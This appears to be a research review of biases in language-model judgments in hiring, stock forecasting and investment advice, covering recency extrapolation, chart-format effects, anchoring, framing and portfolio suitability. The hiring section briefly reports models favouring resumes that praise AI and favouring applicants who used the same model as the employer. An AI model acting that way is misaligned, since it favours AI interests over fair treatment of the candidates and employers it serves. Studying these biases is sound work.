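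*Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues, 2025) found a similar contrast between credentials and names in 12 older models, up to GPT-4o. The study changed the schools and names on real resumes for 40 occupations. School effects were more widespread than the effects of names that signalled gender or race.

None of these results separates a halo effect from an inference about the candidate, because either can raise an overall score. Knowing what a model infers from an institution's name would help. *Prestige over merit* (2025), a study of academic peer review, had a model generate CVs for fictional researchers at institutions of differing prestige, and recorded details such as tenure and citations. If the generated CVs differ more between institutions than real ones do, the model's inference is faulty even without a halo effect.

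Some preferences are hard to explain as inferences about skill. In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026), many models preferred candidates whose resumes expressed trust in AI, although a few showed weak or opposite effects. The preference also appeared for jobs such as chef, where a positive attitude to AI is weaker evidence of useful skills than it may be for an office job.

### Rewritten resumes

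The style of a resume should not affect its rating if the facts stay the same. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, tested this with 102 synthetic candidates for 17 occupations. Each occupation had two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified candidates. The researchers produced five versions of each resume:

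- the original, with bullet points
- a longer version with redundant phrases
- a version in paragraphs
- a version in AI-polished prose
- a version with the kind of errors that software makes when it extracts text from a document

An automatic check for missing facts and added skills removed five of the 510 resumes. Six small open-weight models then scored each of the remaining 505 separately, and the researchers compared the scores of every pair of candidates for the same job.

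Llama-3.1-8B was the most accurate of the six models, scoring the stronger candidate higher in 78.1% of pairs, but rewriting the resumes changed 29.6% of its decisions. Mistral-7B, the next most accurate, chose correctly in 64.4% of pairs, and rewriting changed 41.4% of its decisions. Across the six models, the share of changed decisions ranged from 28.5% to 45.6%.

Some of these changes do little harm. The audit counts a change from a tie to a win as a reversal, and three of the 15 pairs in each occupation had candidates at the same level. But even if the decision changed in every one of those pairs, that would account for only about 20 of Llama's 29.6 percentage points. The other nine or so must come from pairs in which one candidate was stronger, and rewriting may have corrected some of those decisions. The audit also doesn't report how often decisions change when the same input is repeated,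 so it is unclear how much noise contributed.

A method that rarely changes its decisions can still rate candidates poorly. Two traditional keyword-matching methods changed only 4% to 5% of their decisions, but scored the stronger candidate higher in fewer than half of the pairs.

Extraction errors may be the most troubling cause of changed decisions, because applicants cannot see them. They changed 47.2% of Qwen2.5-7B's decisions, while redundant phrases changed 25.2%. But Qwen2.5-7B was not clearly better than keyword matching, so a more capable model might respond differently. The largest model audited had only eight billion parameters, so the results do not show how often current commercial models would change their decisions.

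The audit may also understate the effect of style in a real pool of applicants. In each comparison, both resumes had the same style, so a model biased toward polished prose could raise both scores without changing the winner. Real applicants use different styles. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) simulated pools in which five human-written and five AI-written resumes competed for four interviews. The AI-written summaries kept the content of the human-written ones. In the paper's conference version, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written resumes.

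Tests of resume style need to keep the facts constant. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tests for a preference for longer resumes by adding three bullet points to each job. Those points may give the model new evidence of skill, so a higher score would not necessarily show bias.

### A model's summary of the candidate

Some employers use a model to summarise resumes before a recruiter or another model assesses the candidates. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) showed how a candidate's name can affect the assessment even if the summary omits the name. Four models wrote nearly a million summaries of 1,073 synthetic resumes, each presented under eight names signalling different combinations of race and gender. Each summary had three factual sentences and one that evaluated the candidate's fit for the job.

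The effect takes two steps. First, the candidate's name changes how a model describes them in a summary. The factual sentences stayed largely the same, but the evaluative sentence sometimes differed a good deal. For one candidate for chief executive, Llama-3.1-8B mentioned "the ability to direct staff" under one name and "staff management" under another, which sounds more like something the candidate has already done. Second, another model reads the summary without seeing the name and rates the candidate differently because of the wording.

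To measure the second step, Nghiem and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini and Gemma rate candidates from 1 to 10 using summaries written by Gemma. They calculated how often one name led to a rating of at least 6 and another name did not. If two of a candidate's eight versions pass, for example, 12 of the 28 possible pairs of names disagree, or 43%. The averages were much lower:

| Material rated | Disagreement with GPT-4o-mini | Disagreement with Gemma |
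|---|---|---|
| Original resume | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Evaluative sentence alone | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| Whole summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

The evaluative sentence was unreliable by itself, but the factual sentences offset much of this. With GPT-4o-mini, the whole summary was slightly more stable than the resume. The summary did worse than the resume in the tenth of cases where the evaluative sentences differed most in how much initiative they attributed to the candidate. Ratings of the summary varied by at least two points in 15.2% of these cases, compared with 7.2% for the resume. Nghiem and colleagues interpret this as anchoring on the evaluative sentence.

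Some groups had a consistent advantage when the models rated the resume, but none did when the models rated only the evaluative sentence. An audit that compares average scores between groups would therefore miss the instability, even though a candidate could lose an interview because of it.

When changing the name produced an unusually large change in the evaluative sentence, rerunning the same prompt without changing the name also produced one in 72% to 88% of cases. Names mostly amplified differences in summaries that were already unstable. An employer could generate each summary twice to find about three-quarters of the risky cases and have a person review them. This would not require recording anyone's race or gender. Instability was more common for candidates who had held more jobs and, in most tests, for those who matched the vacancy less well. Passing on only the factual sentences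 might also help, but the study did not test this.

### Earlier scores in the file

An application may reach the model with a recruiter's rating already attached. The best evidence on how this could affect the new rating comes from other kinds of text. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) is based on 185,271 valid ratings from eight models. The models used a scale from 0 to 5 to rate 20 texts, including summaries, code reviews and short stories, but no job applications. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score, chosen at random from below the acceptance mark of 4.

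Seven of the eight models gave lower ratings on average when given this information. The drop ranged from 0.03 points for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The share of ratings at or above 4 dropped by 22 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 14 for GPT-4.1. The averages for these texts are precise because there were many ratings, but 20 texts is a small sample for drawing conclusions about other material.

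The earlier score may not explain the whole drop, because the same prompt also mentioned a revision and an attempt number. In a closer test of GPT-4.1 on one story, calling the story a revision lowered the average rating from 5.00 to 4.80, and adding the attempt number and earlier score lowered it to 4.36. An earlier score of 1 had almost the same effect as one of 3.9. On a summary, however, GPT-4.1's rating rose by about 0.27 points for each additional point in the earlier score.

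A genuine earlier score can be evidence of quality, and the models were not told that these were random. A test with known right answers gives a clearer measure of harm. In one such test, GPT-4.1 classified business messages by whether they complied with a company's rules. Among messages that an older system had classified correctly, GPT-4.1 was right 76.3% of the time without an earlier label and 68.5% with a wrong one. It corrected the older system's mistakes about half as often when shown the wrong label (11.3% versus 21.6%).

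If hiring works the same way, a recruiter's hasty low rating could lower the model's rating too. A manager might then mistake the agreement for independent confirmation, when the recruiter's rating had partly determined the model's. The study used only low earlier scores, so it cannot show whether a high one would raise the model's rating.

The simplest safeguard is to hide the recruiter's rating from the model until it has assessed the candidate, then compare the two ratings. Telling the model to ignore the rating is less dependable. This kind of instruction prevented GPT-4.1's average loss of accuracy on the business messages, but did not reduce the fall in its ratings of the summary. Removing every earlier rating could discard useful evidence, however. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) found that Gemini 2.0 Flash gave strong weight to freelancers' reputations on a job platform,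 which may be reasonable if those reputations reflect completed work.

### Salary history

Salary history may also act as an anchor, but no published experiment seems to have tested its effect on a language model's hiring advice. The available evidence concerns human employers. *Salary Matching and Pay Cut Reduction for Job Seekers with Loss Aversion* (2025) notes that employers in Korea commonly ask for proof of current pay before making a formal offer. Its economic model predicts that offers would still cluster near current pay even if asking about it were illegal, because employers can estimate it from the pay applicants say they expect.

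How much weight a model should give a candidate's current pay, like a famous employer's name, depends on what it is asked to judge. Current pay is evidence of what the candidate would accept, so it could reasonably affect a recommended offer where the law allows. It is weaker evidence of skill, since pay also depends on location and how well the person negotiated. A direct test would change only the salary stated on a resume and ask the model separately for a skill rating and a salary offer.

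## Recency and format effects in forecasts of investment returns

Investment returns soon become known, so researchers can check a model's forecasts against them, which is rarely possible with ratings of job candidates. In tests with past stock returns, GPT-4o's forecasts followed the most recent returns much more closely than the actual subsequent returns did. The forecasts also depended on whether the model was given a chart of prices or returns. Extra training stopped a smaller model from projecting recent returns forward, but its average forecast then became far too high.

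### A short series of weekly returns

Suppose a stock returns −1%, 0%, 1% and 4% in four successive weeks, and its long-run average is 0.2% a week. A forecaster who expects the trend to continue might predict 5% for the fifth week. The right forecast depends on persistence, the share of an unusual return that tends to carry over into the next period. In the simplest case:

forecast = average + persistence × (latest return − average)

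The forecast is 2.1% with a persistence of 0.5. With zero persistence, it is 0.2% regardless of last week's return. A forecaster who overextrapolates assumes that returns are more persistent than they are.

The returns of individual stocks tend to have slightly negative persistence over a few weeks, a pattern called short-term reversal. With a persistence of −0.05, the forecast for the fifth week is about 0.01%, a little below average because the fourth week's return was so high. The tendency is weak, so a careful forecaster would stay close to the average and mostly ignore the fourth week.

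### GPT-4o in the ranking contests

In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) used contests from Forcerank, a website where people ranked ten stocks by their expected return over the next week. For each of 1,283 contests from 2016 and 2017, they gave GPT-4o 12 weeks of returns for the ten stocks, without company names, and asked it to rank the stocks.

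An extra percentage point of return in the latest week raised a stock by 0.39 places in GPT-4o's ranking, while an extra point in the week before raised it by only 0.03. People also favoured recent winners, but the latest week moved their average ranking by only 0.13 places per point. When the researchers replaced the returns with each week's ranking, GPT-4o came close to repeating the latest week's order. Its ranks had a correlation of 0.28 with people's, so the two shared only about 8% of their variation. Unlike GPT-4o, the people could also use news and their knowledge of the companies.

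GPT-4o weighted returns similarly in simulated contests from 2024, after its training data ended, so memory of past prices does not explain the result. It also gave the latest figure about the same weight when the prompt labeled the returns as quarterly changes in cash flow.

Chen and colleagues report that stocks GPT-4o ranked higher tended to perform worse afterward, but the evidence is weak. In their data, the next week's returns tended to reverse those of the second, third and fourth most recent weeks. They had no clear relation to returns in the latest week, which dominated GPT-4o's ranking. After adjusting for company size and other characteristics, the estimates imply that the top-ranked stock earned about 0.18 percentage points less over the following week than the bottom-ranked one, a gap that could easily be chance. When GPT-4o saw 24 weeks of returns, the gap was about 0.35 points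 and statistically significant.

The ranking that the prompt required also cannot show how strongly a model projects a trend. A forecaster who expected last week's winner to lead by 0.01% would give the same ranking as one who expected it to lead by 5%.

### Trending and alternating series

Chen and colleagues found stronger evidence of error when they varied the pattern of returns they showed GPT-4o. They gave the model 12 months of returns on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and asked whether the market would rise, fall or stay level over the next six months. They scored the answers from −1 for a fall to 1 for a rise. An extra point of return in the latest month raised the score by 0.09, and returns in earlier months had smaller effects. None of the 12 monthly returns had a measurable relation to the market's actual return over the next six months.

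The researchers then repeated the question with artificial returns. In some series, good months usually followed good months, and in others, good and bad months alternated. If the alternation is strong, a good latest month should slightly lower a six-month forecast. GPT-4o's answers hardly reflected this. An extra point in the latest month raised the score by 0.066 in the most persistent series and by 0.059 in the most strongly alternating one.

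Changing the prompt helped only a little. On the S&P 500 question, telling GPT-4o to think step by step barely changed the effect of the latest month on its forecast, and telling it to avoid human biases slightly increased that effect. The best prompt included a summary of research on investors' habit of expecting trends to continue and an instruction to consider whether the recent pattern would reverse. It cut the effect of the latest month by about 30% and the combined effect of all 12 months by 24%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o1-preview extrapolated about as much as GPT-4o on the original question.

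### Optimistic averages and narrow ranges

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues drew 500 stock-month pairs from 1926 to 2023. They gave GPT-4o five to ten years of monthly returns for each stock and had it forecast the next month's return. It also gave a low figure that the return had a 10% chance of falling below and a high figure that it had a 10% chance of exceeding, so 80% of returns should have fallen between the two. The table compares GPT-4o's answers with a simple alternative based on the average and spread of the same returns.

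| | GPT-4o | Past returns |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast for the month | 2.00% | 1.38% |
| Outcomes inside the 80% range | 69.3% | 78.0% |
| Outcomes above the range | 19.3% | 10.6% |
| Outcomes below the range | 11.4% | 11.4% |

The actual returns averaged 1.12%. Monthly returns vary so much that the gap between this figure and GPT-4o's average could be due to chance (p = 0.11), but the gap between GPT-4o's forecasts and the data it saw is statistically significant.

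GPT-4o's ranges were too narrow because it underestimated large gains. Its high figure averaged 10.3%, compared with 14.1% in the past data, while its low figure was about right. Chief financial officers did much worse in an earlier survey, in which only 36% of market returns fell inside their 80% ranges.

How optimistic the forecasts are depends on the question. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that AI models forecast an average return of 6.80% a year for the US stock market over ten years, slightly below the 7.13% that human investors expected. But when Chen and colleagues showed GPT-4o a stock's past monthly returns and asked for its average monthly return over the next ten years, the average answer was 4.11% a month, or about 62% a year. The investments and models differed, but a gap this large suggests that past returns in the prompt can override what a model has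 learned about ordinary market returns.

### Price charts and return charts

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the format of the data changes the forecast. They used the same 500 cases and showed GPT-4o the last 12 months either as a line chart of prices or as a bar chart of monthly returns. The charts contain the same information, since each return is the percentage change from one price to the next, but they can look quite different. A stock that rises from 100 to 102, 104 and 106 appears as a climbing line on a price chart and as three bars of almost equal height on a return chart.

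GPT-4o's forecasts were 1.76 percentage points a month higher when it was given return charts than when it was given price charts. They were above the average past return with return charts and below it with price charts. Asking for a future price instead of a future return made little difference. In the 2019 experiment on people that inspired this test, return charts made participants less optimistic than price charts did. A climbing line may encourage people to expect further growth, but why GPT-4o responded in the opposite way is unknown.

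This shift is hard to justify by the choice of chart, which is often an app's default setting and provides no information about the stock. The shift is also larger than the average monthly return in the data, so two clients who upload screenshots of the same stock from different apps could receive very different forecasts.

The format also affected how much weight GPT-4o gave to recent weeks. An extra point of return in the latest week raised a contest stock by 0.06 places when GPT-4o ranked the stocks from price charts, compared with 0.39 when it read the numbers. Past weekly returns explained only 2% of the variation in the chart-based rankings, compared with 35% for the rankings based on numbers, so GPT-4o may have read the charts poorly. The smaller effect of the latest week therefore does not show that charts improve the rankings.

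### Correcting extrapolation by further training

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, asked for numerical forecasts, which measure the strength of extrapolation more directly than ranks do. They gave Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, 12 months of anonymous returns for S&P 500 companies and asked for the next month's return. They then tried two instructions and a correction by fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). Each example paired a return history from 2001 to 2011 with the return that followed. The training adjusted a small set of added parameters and left the original ones unchanged. The test used returns from 2016 to 2024.

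| Forecast or outcome | Change for each extra point of return in the latest month |
|---|---|
| Original model | +0.39 points |
| Told to be a rational investor | +0.43 points |
| Warned about extrapolation | +0.23 points |
| After fine-tuning | −0.12 points |
| Actual returns | −0.05 points |

If a stock had returned ten percentage points more than usual last month, the original model's forecast was about four points higher, while the actual return tended to be about half a point lower. Fine-tuning reversed the direction of the error. Stocks with higher forecasts did slightly worse than others before fine-tuning and slightly better after it.

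After the correction, the fine-tuned model expected more than twice as much reversal as the data showed. Its average forecast also rose to 2.9% a month, from the original model's 1.1%, which had matched the actual average. The fine-tuned model might therefore help a client choose between stocks, but it would badly mislead a client who asked what returns to expect. Even for choosing stocks, its value was small because its forecasts explained only about 0.1% of the variation in returns.

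Gao and colleagues also ran a test with artificial series, for which they could calculate the best forecast. When the original model raised its forecast by ten points after seeing a new figure, the outcome fell short of the forecast by 2.6 to 4.6 points on average, depending on how persistent the series was. After fine-tuning on the calculated forecasts, the shortfall was at most 0.7 points and no longer statistically significant. In both tests, the training examples had the same form as the test questions, so the results do not show whether the model would also extrapolate less in an ordinary conversation about a fund.

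### Other models and kinds of evidence

The strength of overextrapolation varies between models. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026), which analyses forecasts separately from preferences such as loss aversion, also used artificial series. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash forecast as if the series were more persistent than they were, while larger models from the same companies came close to the true persistence. Size alone may not prevent the bias, since Gemini 2.5 Pro extrapolated on Chen and colleagues' market question.

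The pattern also appears when models trade with each other. Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, built simulated markets using 14 models. A share always had a fundamental value of 14 units. After a price rise, the models forecast further rises, especially over longer horizons, and they traded on their forecasts more consistently than human investors usually do. Expecting a rise is not always a mistake in such a market, because other traders may push the price up. Prices strayed far from the fundamental value in markets of GPT-4o mini agents but stayed almost exactly on it in markets of DeepSeek V3 agents.

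In *Your AI, Not Your View*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave six models equally strong written arguments for following a stock's recent trend and for betting against it, and most of the models preferred to bet against it. A model that extrapolates from a table of returns may therefore recommend betting against the trend when a client describes the choice in words.

The newest evidence concerns news rather than return histories. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) tested decision models, the same kind of system as Jev, on company news from January to July 2026. The commercial models' forecasts correlated weakly with price moves between the previous close and the market's opening, but not with moves after the opening, when a client could act. None of the models could tell whether a stock's price had moved too much or too little in response to the news.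 A forecaster needs a similar judgment to predict whether a recent move will continue or reverse.

### The cost to a client

Many investors could be exposed to these errors. According to figures cited in *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases*, Markus' Academy's summary of a talk by Chen's co-author Clifton Green, 57% of investors use AI for stock research, and about a third of those use it for final decisions to buy or sell. No published experiment seems to have given clients such forecasts and measured their gains or losses, so the financial cost has to be estimated.

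Trading costs are the most predictable loss. If a model ranks ten stocks by last week's returns, and that ranking is nearly random from week to week, a client who always holds the top-ranked stock will switch about 47 times a year. At an assumed cost of 0.1% per switch, the client would lose nearly 5% a year to trading, with no evidence that the rankings help. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) found that portfolios based on simple questions such as "Which stocks should I buy?" did not beat an index of Spanish stocks between April 2025 and January 2026. More structured prompts did better, but the test lasted only ten months.

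Optimistic forecasts can also harm clients by leading them to plan badly. An investment of $10,000 would grow to about $12,680 in a year at GPT-4o's average forecast of 2.0% a month, but to only about $11,430 at the actual average of 1.12%. A client who relied on the forecast might save too little or take on too much risk for the return.

A model's advice on a whole portfolio can add to a client's risk even when the model makes no forecast. If a client holds 60% in stocks and 40% in bonds, and stocks rise by 20% while bonds stay level, stocks drift to about 64% of the portfolio. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) found that models' recommended stock shares moved almost one-for-one with this drift, about twice as much as those of real households. After a long rise in stocks, a client who followed such advice would have more to lose if prices fell.

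Researchers have not yet published a test of the chart effect on the models clients use now, or measured how often clients act on a forecast. A client can check a forecast by giving the model the same history once as prices and once as returns. If the two forecasts differ by more than repeated runs of the same prompt do, the format is influencing the advice.

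## Loss aversion, framing and the fit of investment advice to the client

What a client should buy depends on how much risk the client wants and can bear, as well as on expected returns. A model that forecasts returns well can therefore still give poor advice if it weighs gains and losses in a way that doesn't suit the client. In experiments, irrelevant wording and images changed models' investment judgments, and the portfolios they recommended depended heavily on how clients described their own appetite for risk. Findings on loss aversion in models conflict, and loss-averse advice is not necessarily an error, since the client may be loss-averse too.

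### Beliefs and preferences

Economists distinguish beliefs about what will happen from preferences among the possible outcomes. Beliefs can be wrong in a way that preferences cannot, and new evidence should change beliefs according to Bayes' rule. Preferences can still be inconsistent. Expected utility theory, the usual standard of rational choice, requires a person to judge options by their final outcomes and the probabilities of those outcomes.

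Bini and colleagues illustrate an inconsistent preference with two choices that Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979. In the first, a person receives $1,000 and then chooses between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In the second, the person receives $2,000 and then chooses between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. In both, the certain option leaves the person with $1,500, and the gamble leaves $1,000 or $2,000 with equal probability. Yet most people take the certain option in the first and the gamble in the second.

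The usual explanation for this reversal is diminishing sensitivity, which means each further dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before. Losing $1,000 then feels less than twice as bad as losing $500, so an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing seems better than a certain loss of $500. Loss aversion alone does not explain the reversal, because if every lost dollar counted double, both options would count as a loss of $1,000.

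GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro showed the human reversal in all 100 of their answers, even though each prompt contained both choices. Llama 3 70B took the certain option every time. On a separate question that tested loss aversion, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the loss-averse answer 88% of the time and Claude 3 Opus 66%, but GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B never did. GPT-4's results show that a model can respond to loss wording without being loss-averse.

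### Larger models and human-like preferences

Bini and colleagues asked 12 models released between 2022 and 2024 ten questions about beliefs and six about preferences. Newer and larger models gave more rational answers about beliefs. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten belief questions rationally in most runs, while the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash did so for five and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro for two.

The trend was the opposite for questions about preferences. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer most of the time on four of the six questions, compared with three for the smaller Claude 3 Haiku and one for the older Claude 2. Across the four model families, newer models gave significantly fewer rational answers about preferences and significantly more human-like ones. Larger models also gave significantly fewer rational answers, but not significantly more human-like ones.

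An investment task gave a similar result. Six models received price charts of 1,000 stocks and decided how much of a fixed sum to invest in each. The larger models' decisions depended more on how visually striking the price path was, which also influences people.

Bini and colleagues suggest two reasons for the contrast, neither of which they tested. More data and computing power may help larger models find the statistically correct answer to a question about beliefs. Training on human feedback, which rewards the answers that people rate highly, may teach models human preferences.

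*AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) offers some support for the second. Across 50 models, training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty increased risk aversion. But this doesn't explain the reversal in the pair of gambles, because a more risk-averse model should take the certain option both times.

Another possible explanation is that the models memorized the original experiments. Textbooks give the correct answer to famous problems about beliefs, but for problems about preferences they mostly report what people choose. A larger model that has memorized more of this literature could therefore give more rational answers about beliefs and more human-like answers about preferences. A test of corrective prompts by Bini and colleagues fits this explanation. When they gave the models a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings and told them to avoid the mistakes it described,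 rational answers to three of the preference questions fell by about 29 percentage points. A one-sentence instruction to act as a rational investor worked better, but raised rational answers about preferences by only 4.3 points.

### Conflicting evidence on loss aversion

A larger study by Keshavarz, Seagraves and Sirmans, *Artificially Biased Intelligence* (2026), tested 48 models for 11 biases in financial decisions. According to LeCompte's *AIs Only Human?*, the researchers used 25 pairs of prompts for each bias, or 275 per model.

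*Testing how AI makes investment-related decisions* (Schmitt, 2026) reports that models were much more likely to recommend a bond described as having a 90% chance of keeping its investment-grade rating than the same bond described as having a 10% chance of losing it. When models had all the information needed to value a stock, being told that it had traded at $50 a year earlier still influenced their valuation. Newer models were less prone to framing and anchoring than older ones, but much more loss-averse.

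Other studies found models less loss-averse than people. Yee and Sharma (2026), in *Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models*, found weak loss aversion in four models when the prompt included no investor profile. With a profile, loss aversion reached or exceeded human levels. *Artificial Finance* (2025) put common questions about financial decisions to seven models and found that they mostly weighed the options by probability and showed little sign of human biases.

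Differences in scenario may explain part of the disagreement. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) suggests that models learn from language how people choose in particular contexts, so a model could respond differently to a gamble about health than to an equivalent one about money. If so, a single loss-aversion score for a model is a poor guide to the advice it would give a particular client.

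### When loss-averse advice is an error

Suppose a fund has an equal chance of gaining 20% or losing 10% in a year. A client who gives losses λ times the weight of gains values it at

0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × λ × 10 = 10 − 5λ

The value is positive when λ is below 2, so the fund suits a client whose λ is 1.5 but not one whose λ is 2.5. A model that behaved as if λ were 2.5 for everyone would advise both clients against the fund, which would be wrong for the first. A model with no loss aversion would recommend it to both, even though it doesn't suit the second.

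Good advice sometimes means questioning the client's first reaction to a loss. If each year's result is independent of the others, the fund has a 50% chance of losing money in one year but only a 17% chance of being below its starting value after ten. A client saving for retirement who refuses the fund because of the one-year figure may accept it after seeing the ten-year figure. An advisor should explain the difference and leave the choice to the client.

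The test of loss-averse advice is therefore whether it changes with the client's aims and stays the same when only the wording changes. A study that scores a model's own choices between gambles cannot test this, because the prompt includes no client. Yee and Sharma's result suggests that models can adjust to a description of an investor, although their models simulated investors rather than advising them.

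### Advice that follows the wording

The evidence that wording affects investment judgments is stronger than the evidence on loss aversion. CFA Institute's *Managing LLM Bias in Investing* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine OpenAI models evaluated the same financial figures in positive or negative wording. Each model received 900 prompts across ten scenarios. The wording most strongly and consistently affected evaluations of client retention and of drawdown, the fall in an investment's value from its peak. The drawdown result matters because clients are most likely to ask about a fall when deciding whether to sell.

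Defining framing bias in the prompt did little to reduce it. Rewriting the prompt by hand to include both the positive and the negative view helped most, as did stating both probabilities in Zhang and colleagues' medical and financial scenarios. A second model that detected and rewrote one-sided prompts also helped in most cases. An investment firm could build such a model into its software, but a client who types a worried question into a chatbot would have to add the other side themselves. In Axios' *ChatGPT loves this bull market. Human investors are more cautious* (2025), Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT, similarly recommends asking for the case for and against an investment, because a model asked whether to invest may just agree.

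Irrelevant material can also change a recommendation without changing the model's beliefs. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) had eight GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, choose repeatedly between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that paid either $10 or −$10. A good stock had a 75% chance of paying $10, and a bad one had 25%. The models did not know which kind of stock they had, but could learn from the payoffs. Before each choice, they saw a picture and described what it brought to mind. Zheng told them that the picture had nothing to do with the investment.

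A good stock gains $5 on average and a bad one loses $5, so a stock has a higher average payoff than the bond only when the chance that it is good exceeds 80%. If good and bad stocks are equally likely at first, that chance rises to 75% after one gain and 90% after two. An investor who wants the highest average payoff should therefore keep the bond after one gain and switch to the stock after two, regardless of the picture shown.

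The models were 16.8 percentage points more likely to choose the stock after seeing a positive picture than after seeing a negative one. Their estimates of the chance that the stock was good hardly changed and stayed close to the correct values. The effect persisted when Zheng told the models to base their choice on their latest estimate. But when the models had to estimate the probability immediately after seeing the picture, it affected their estimates too. The gap between the models' estimates and their choices may therefore depend partly on the order of the questions.

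The GPT-5 models were less affected by the pictures. Few clients send a model unrelated pictures, but many mention a recent success or disappointment in the conversation. Checking whether a model's probabilities are right would not show that such a remark had changed its recommendation.

Further training on irrelevant text had a similar effect. After Zheng trained GPT-4o mini on positive restaurant reviews, the model chose the stock 51% of the time, compared with 42% after training on negative ones. The figures were 59% for positive financial news and 34% for negative. A company that adapts a model to its own documents could therefore unintentionally change how much risk the model recommends.

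### The weight of self-reported risk tolerance

Advice may be unaffected by irrelevant wording and still not reflect important facts about the client. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) tested this with 1,000 synthetic clients and four models: GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and two smaller versions of GPT-5.4, Mini and Nano. Each profile gave details such as age, income, savings, debt, investment timeline and risk tolerance, from conservative to aggressive. Ross and Lo varied these details almost independently, so old clients were about as likely as young ones to be rich or cautious. The models then divided each client's money among 20 products.

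Ross and Lo trained simple statistical models to predict the recommended allocations from the profiles. They measured how much each client characteristic contributed to the predictions and converted the contributions into shares that add up to 1. Their measure of concentration is the sum of the squared shares. If risk tolerance has a share of 0.8 and two other characteristics have 0.1 each, the concentration is

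0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.66

Three equal shares would give 0.33, and a single characteristic that determined everything would give 1.

The paper's summary says that risk tolerance carried 57% to 88% of the predictive weight in most models, and that GPT-5.4 spread the weight more evenly. The detailed results vary more, both between models and between types of investment:

| Recommended share of | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 Nano | GPT-5.4 Mini | GPT-5.4 |
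|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 88% | 69% | 54% | 55% |
| Bonds | 74% | 58% | 39% | 52% |
| Real estate | 52% | 60% | 22% | 33% |
| Cash and savings | 82% | 37% | 23% | Below 30% |

The figures measure how much weight risk tolerance had in predicting each allocation. For cash, GPT-5.4 relied most on the client's liquid assets, which is sensible because a client with little ready money needs a reserve.

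A high concentration can be appropriate. For tax-advantaged accounts, GPT-4o's allocations depended mainly on whether the client had an education goal (84% of the weight). That group included a college savings plan, which is of little use to a client with nobody to educate. Risk tolerance should also strongly influence how much a client holds in stocks, according to earlier research cited by Ross and Lo. Ross and Lo did not test human advisors on the same profiles, so their results do not show whether people would use more of the information.

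Relying less on a single client trait does not guarantee more individual advice either. GPT-4o relied most heavily on risk tolerance, yet its portfolios differed more from client to client than those of the GPT-5.4 models. Requiring the models to search the web first reduced the weight of risk tolerance in some allocations, for example from 82% to 42% in GPT-4o's cash allocations. But it raised that weight from 54% to 63% in GPT-5.4 Mini's stock allocations, and it made all three GPT-5.4 models' portfolios more alike across clients.

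### The duty to give suitable advice

Ross and Lo explain that financial advisors have a legal duty to recommend investments that suit the individual client. Most tests of bias lack this standard. Advisors must consider both the client's willingness to take risk and their capacity for it, which depends on resources, time horizon and need for ready money. Automated investment services have a similar duty.

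Suppose two clients each have $200,000 and describe themselves as aggressive investors. One is 30 and saving for retirement, and the other is 60 and needs the money to buy a home in two years. If a model puts 80% of both portfolios in stocks and stocks fall 30%, each client loses $48,000. The younger client has decades to recover, but the older one may have to give up the home. The recommendation matches both clients' willingness to take risk but only the younger client's capacity to absorb losses.

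Ross and Lo argue that a rule based mainly on one characteristic cannot meet the legal standard, even if experts disagree about the best portfolio for each client. This is a good reason to test a model before using it with clients. However, concentration is measured across the advice given to all 1,000 clients, while suitability has to be judged for each client. A model that based its advice only on risk tolerance would still give many of them suitable portfolios, and Ross and Lo do not count how many received unsuitable ones. A more direct test would keep risk tolerance constant, shorten the timeline from 30 years to two and measure how far the share in stocks falls.

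Models can also have investment preferences that no client requested. Besides the preference for betting against trends, Lee and colleagues found signs of this in choices about 427 large US stocks. Given balanced arguments for buying and selling a stock, some models repeatedly chose the same side. DeepSeek-V3 did so most consistently for the largest companies, scoring 0.86 for the largest quarter and 0.67 for the smallest quarter on a scale from 0 (an even split) to 1 (unanimous answers). When the arguments in a client's file are balanced, such a preference could decide the recommendation.

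### Recommended portfolios and a world index fund

Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann, in *Biased echoes*, examined the portfolios themselves. They asked ChatGPT 3.5, Copilot and Gemini how to invest $10,000 for a client aged 15, 30 or 50 with low, medium or high willingness to take risk. They repeated each prompt ten times, for a total of 270, and compared the answers with a fund that holds stocks from around the world. The portfolios were riskier on all five of the study's measures:

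- **Country:** US companies made up over 93% of the stocks, compared with 59% in the world fund.
- **Sector:** Technology had about 5 percentage points more of the money than in the world fund, and consumer goods and services that sell best in good times had about 8 points more.
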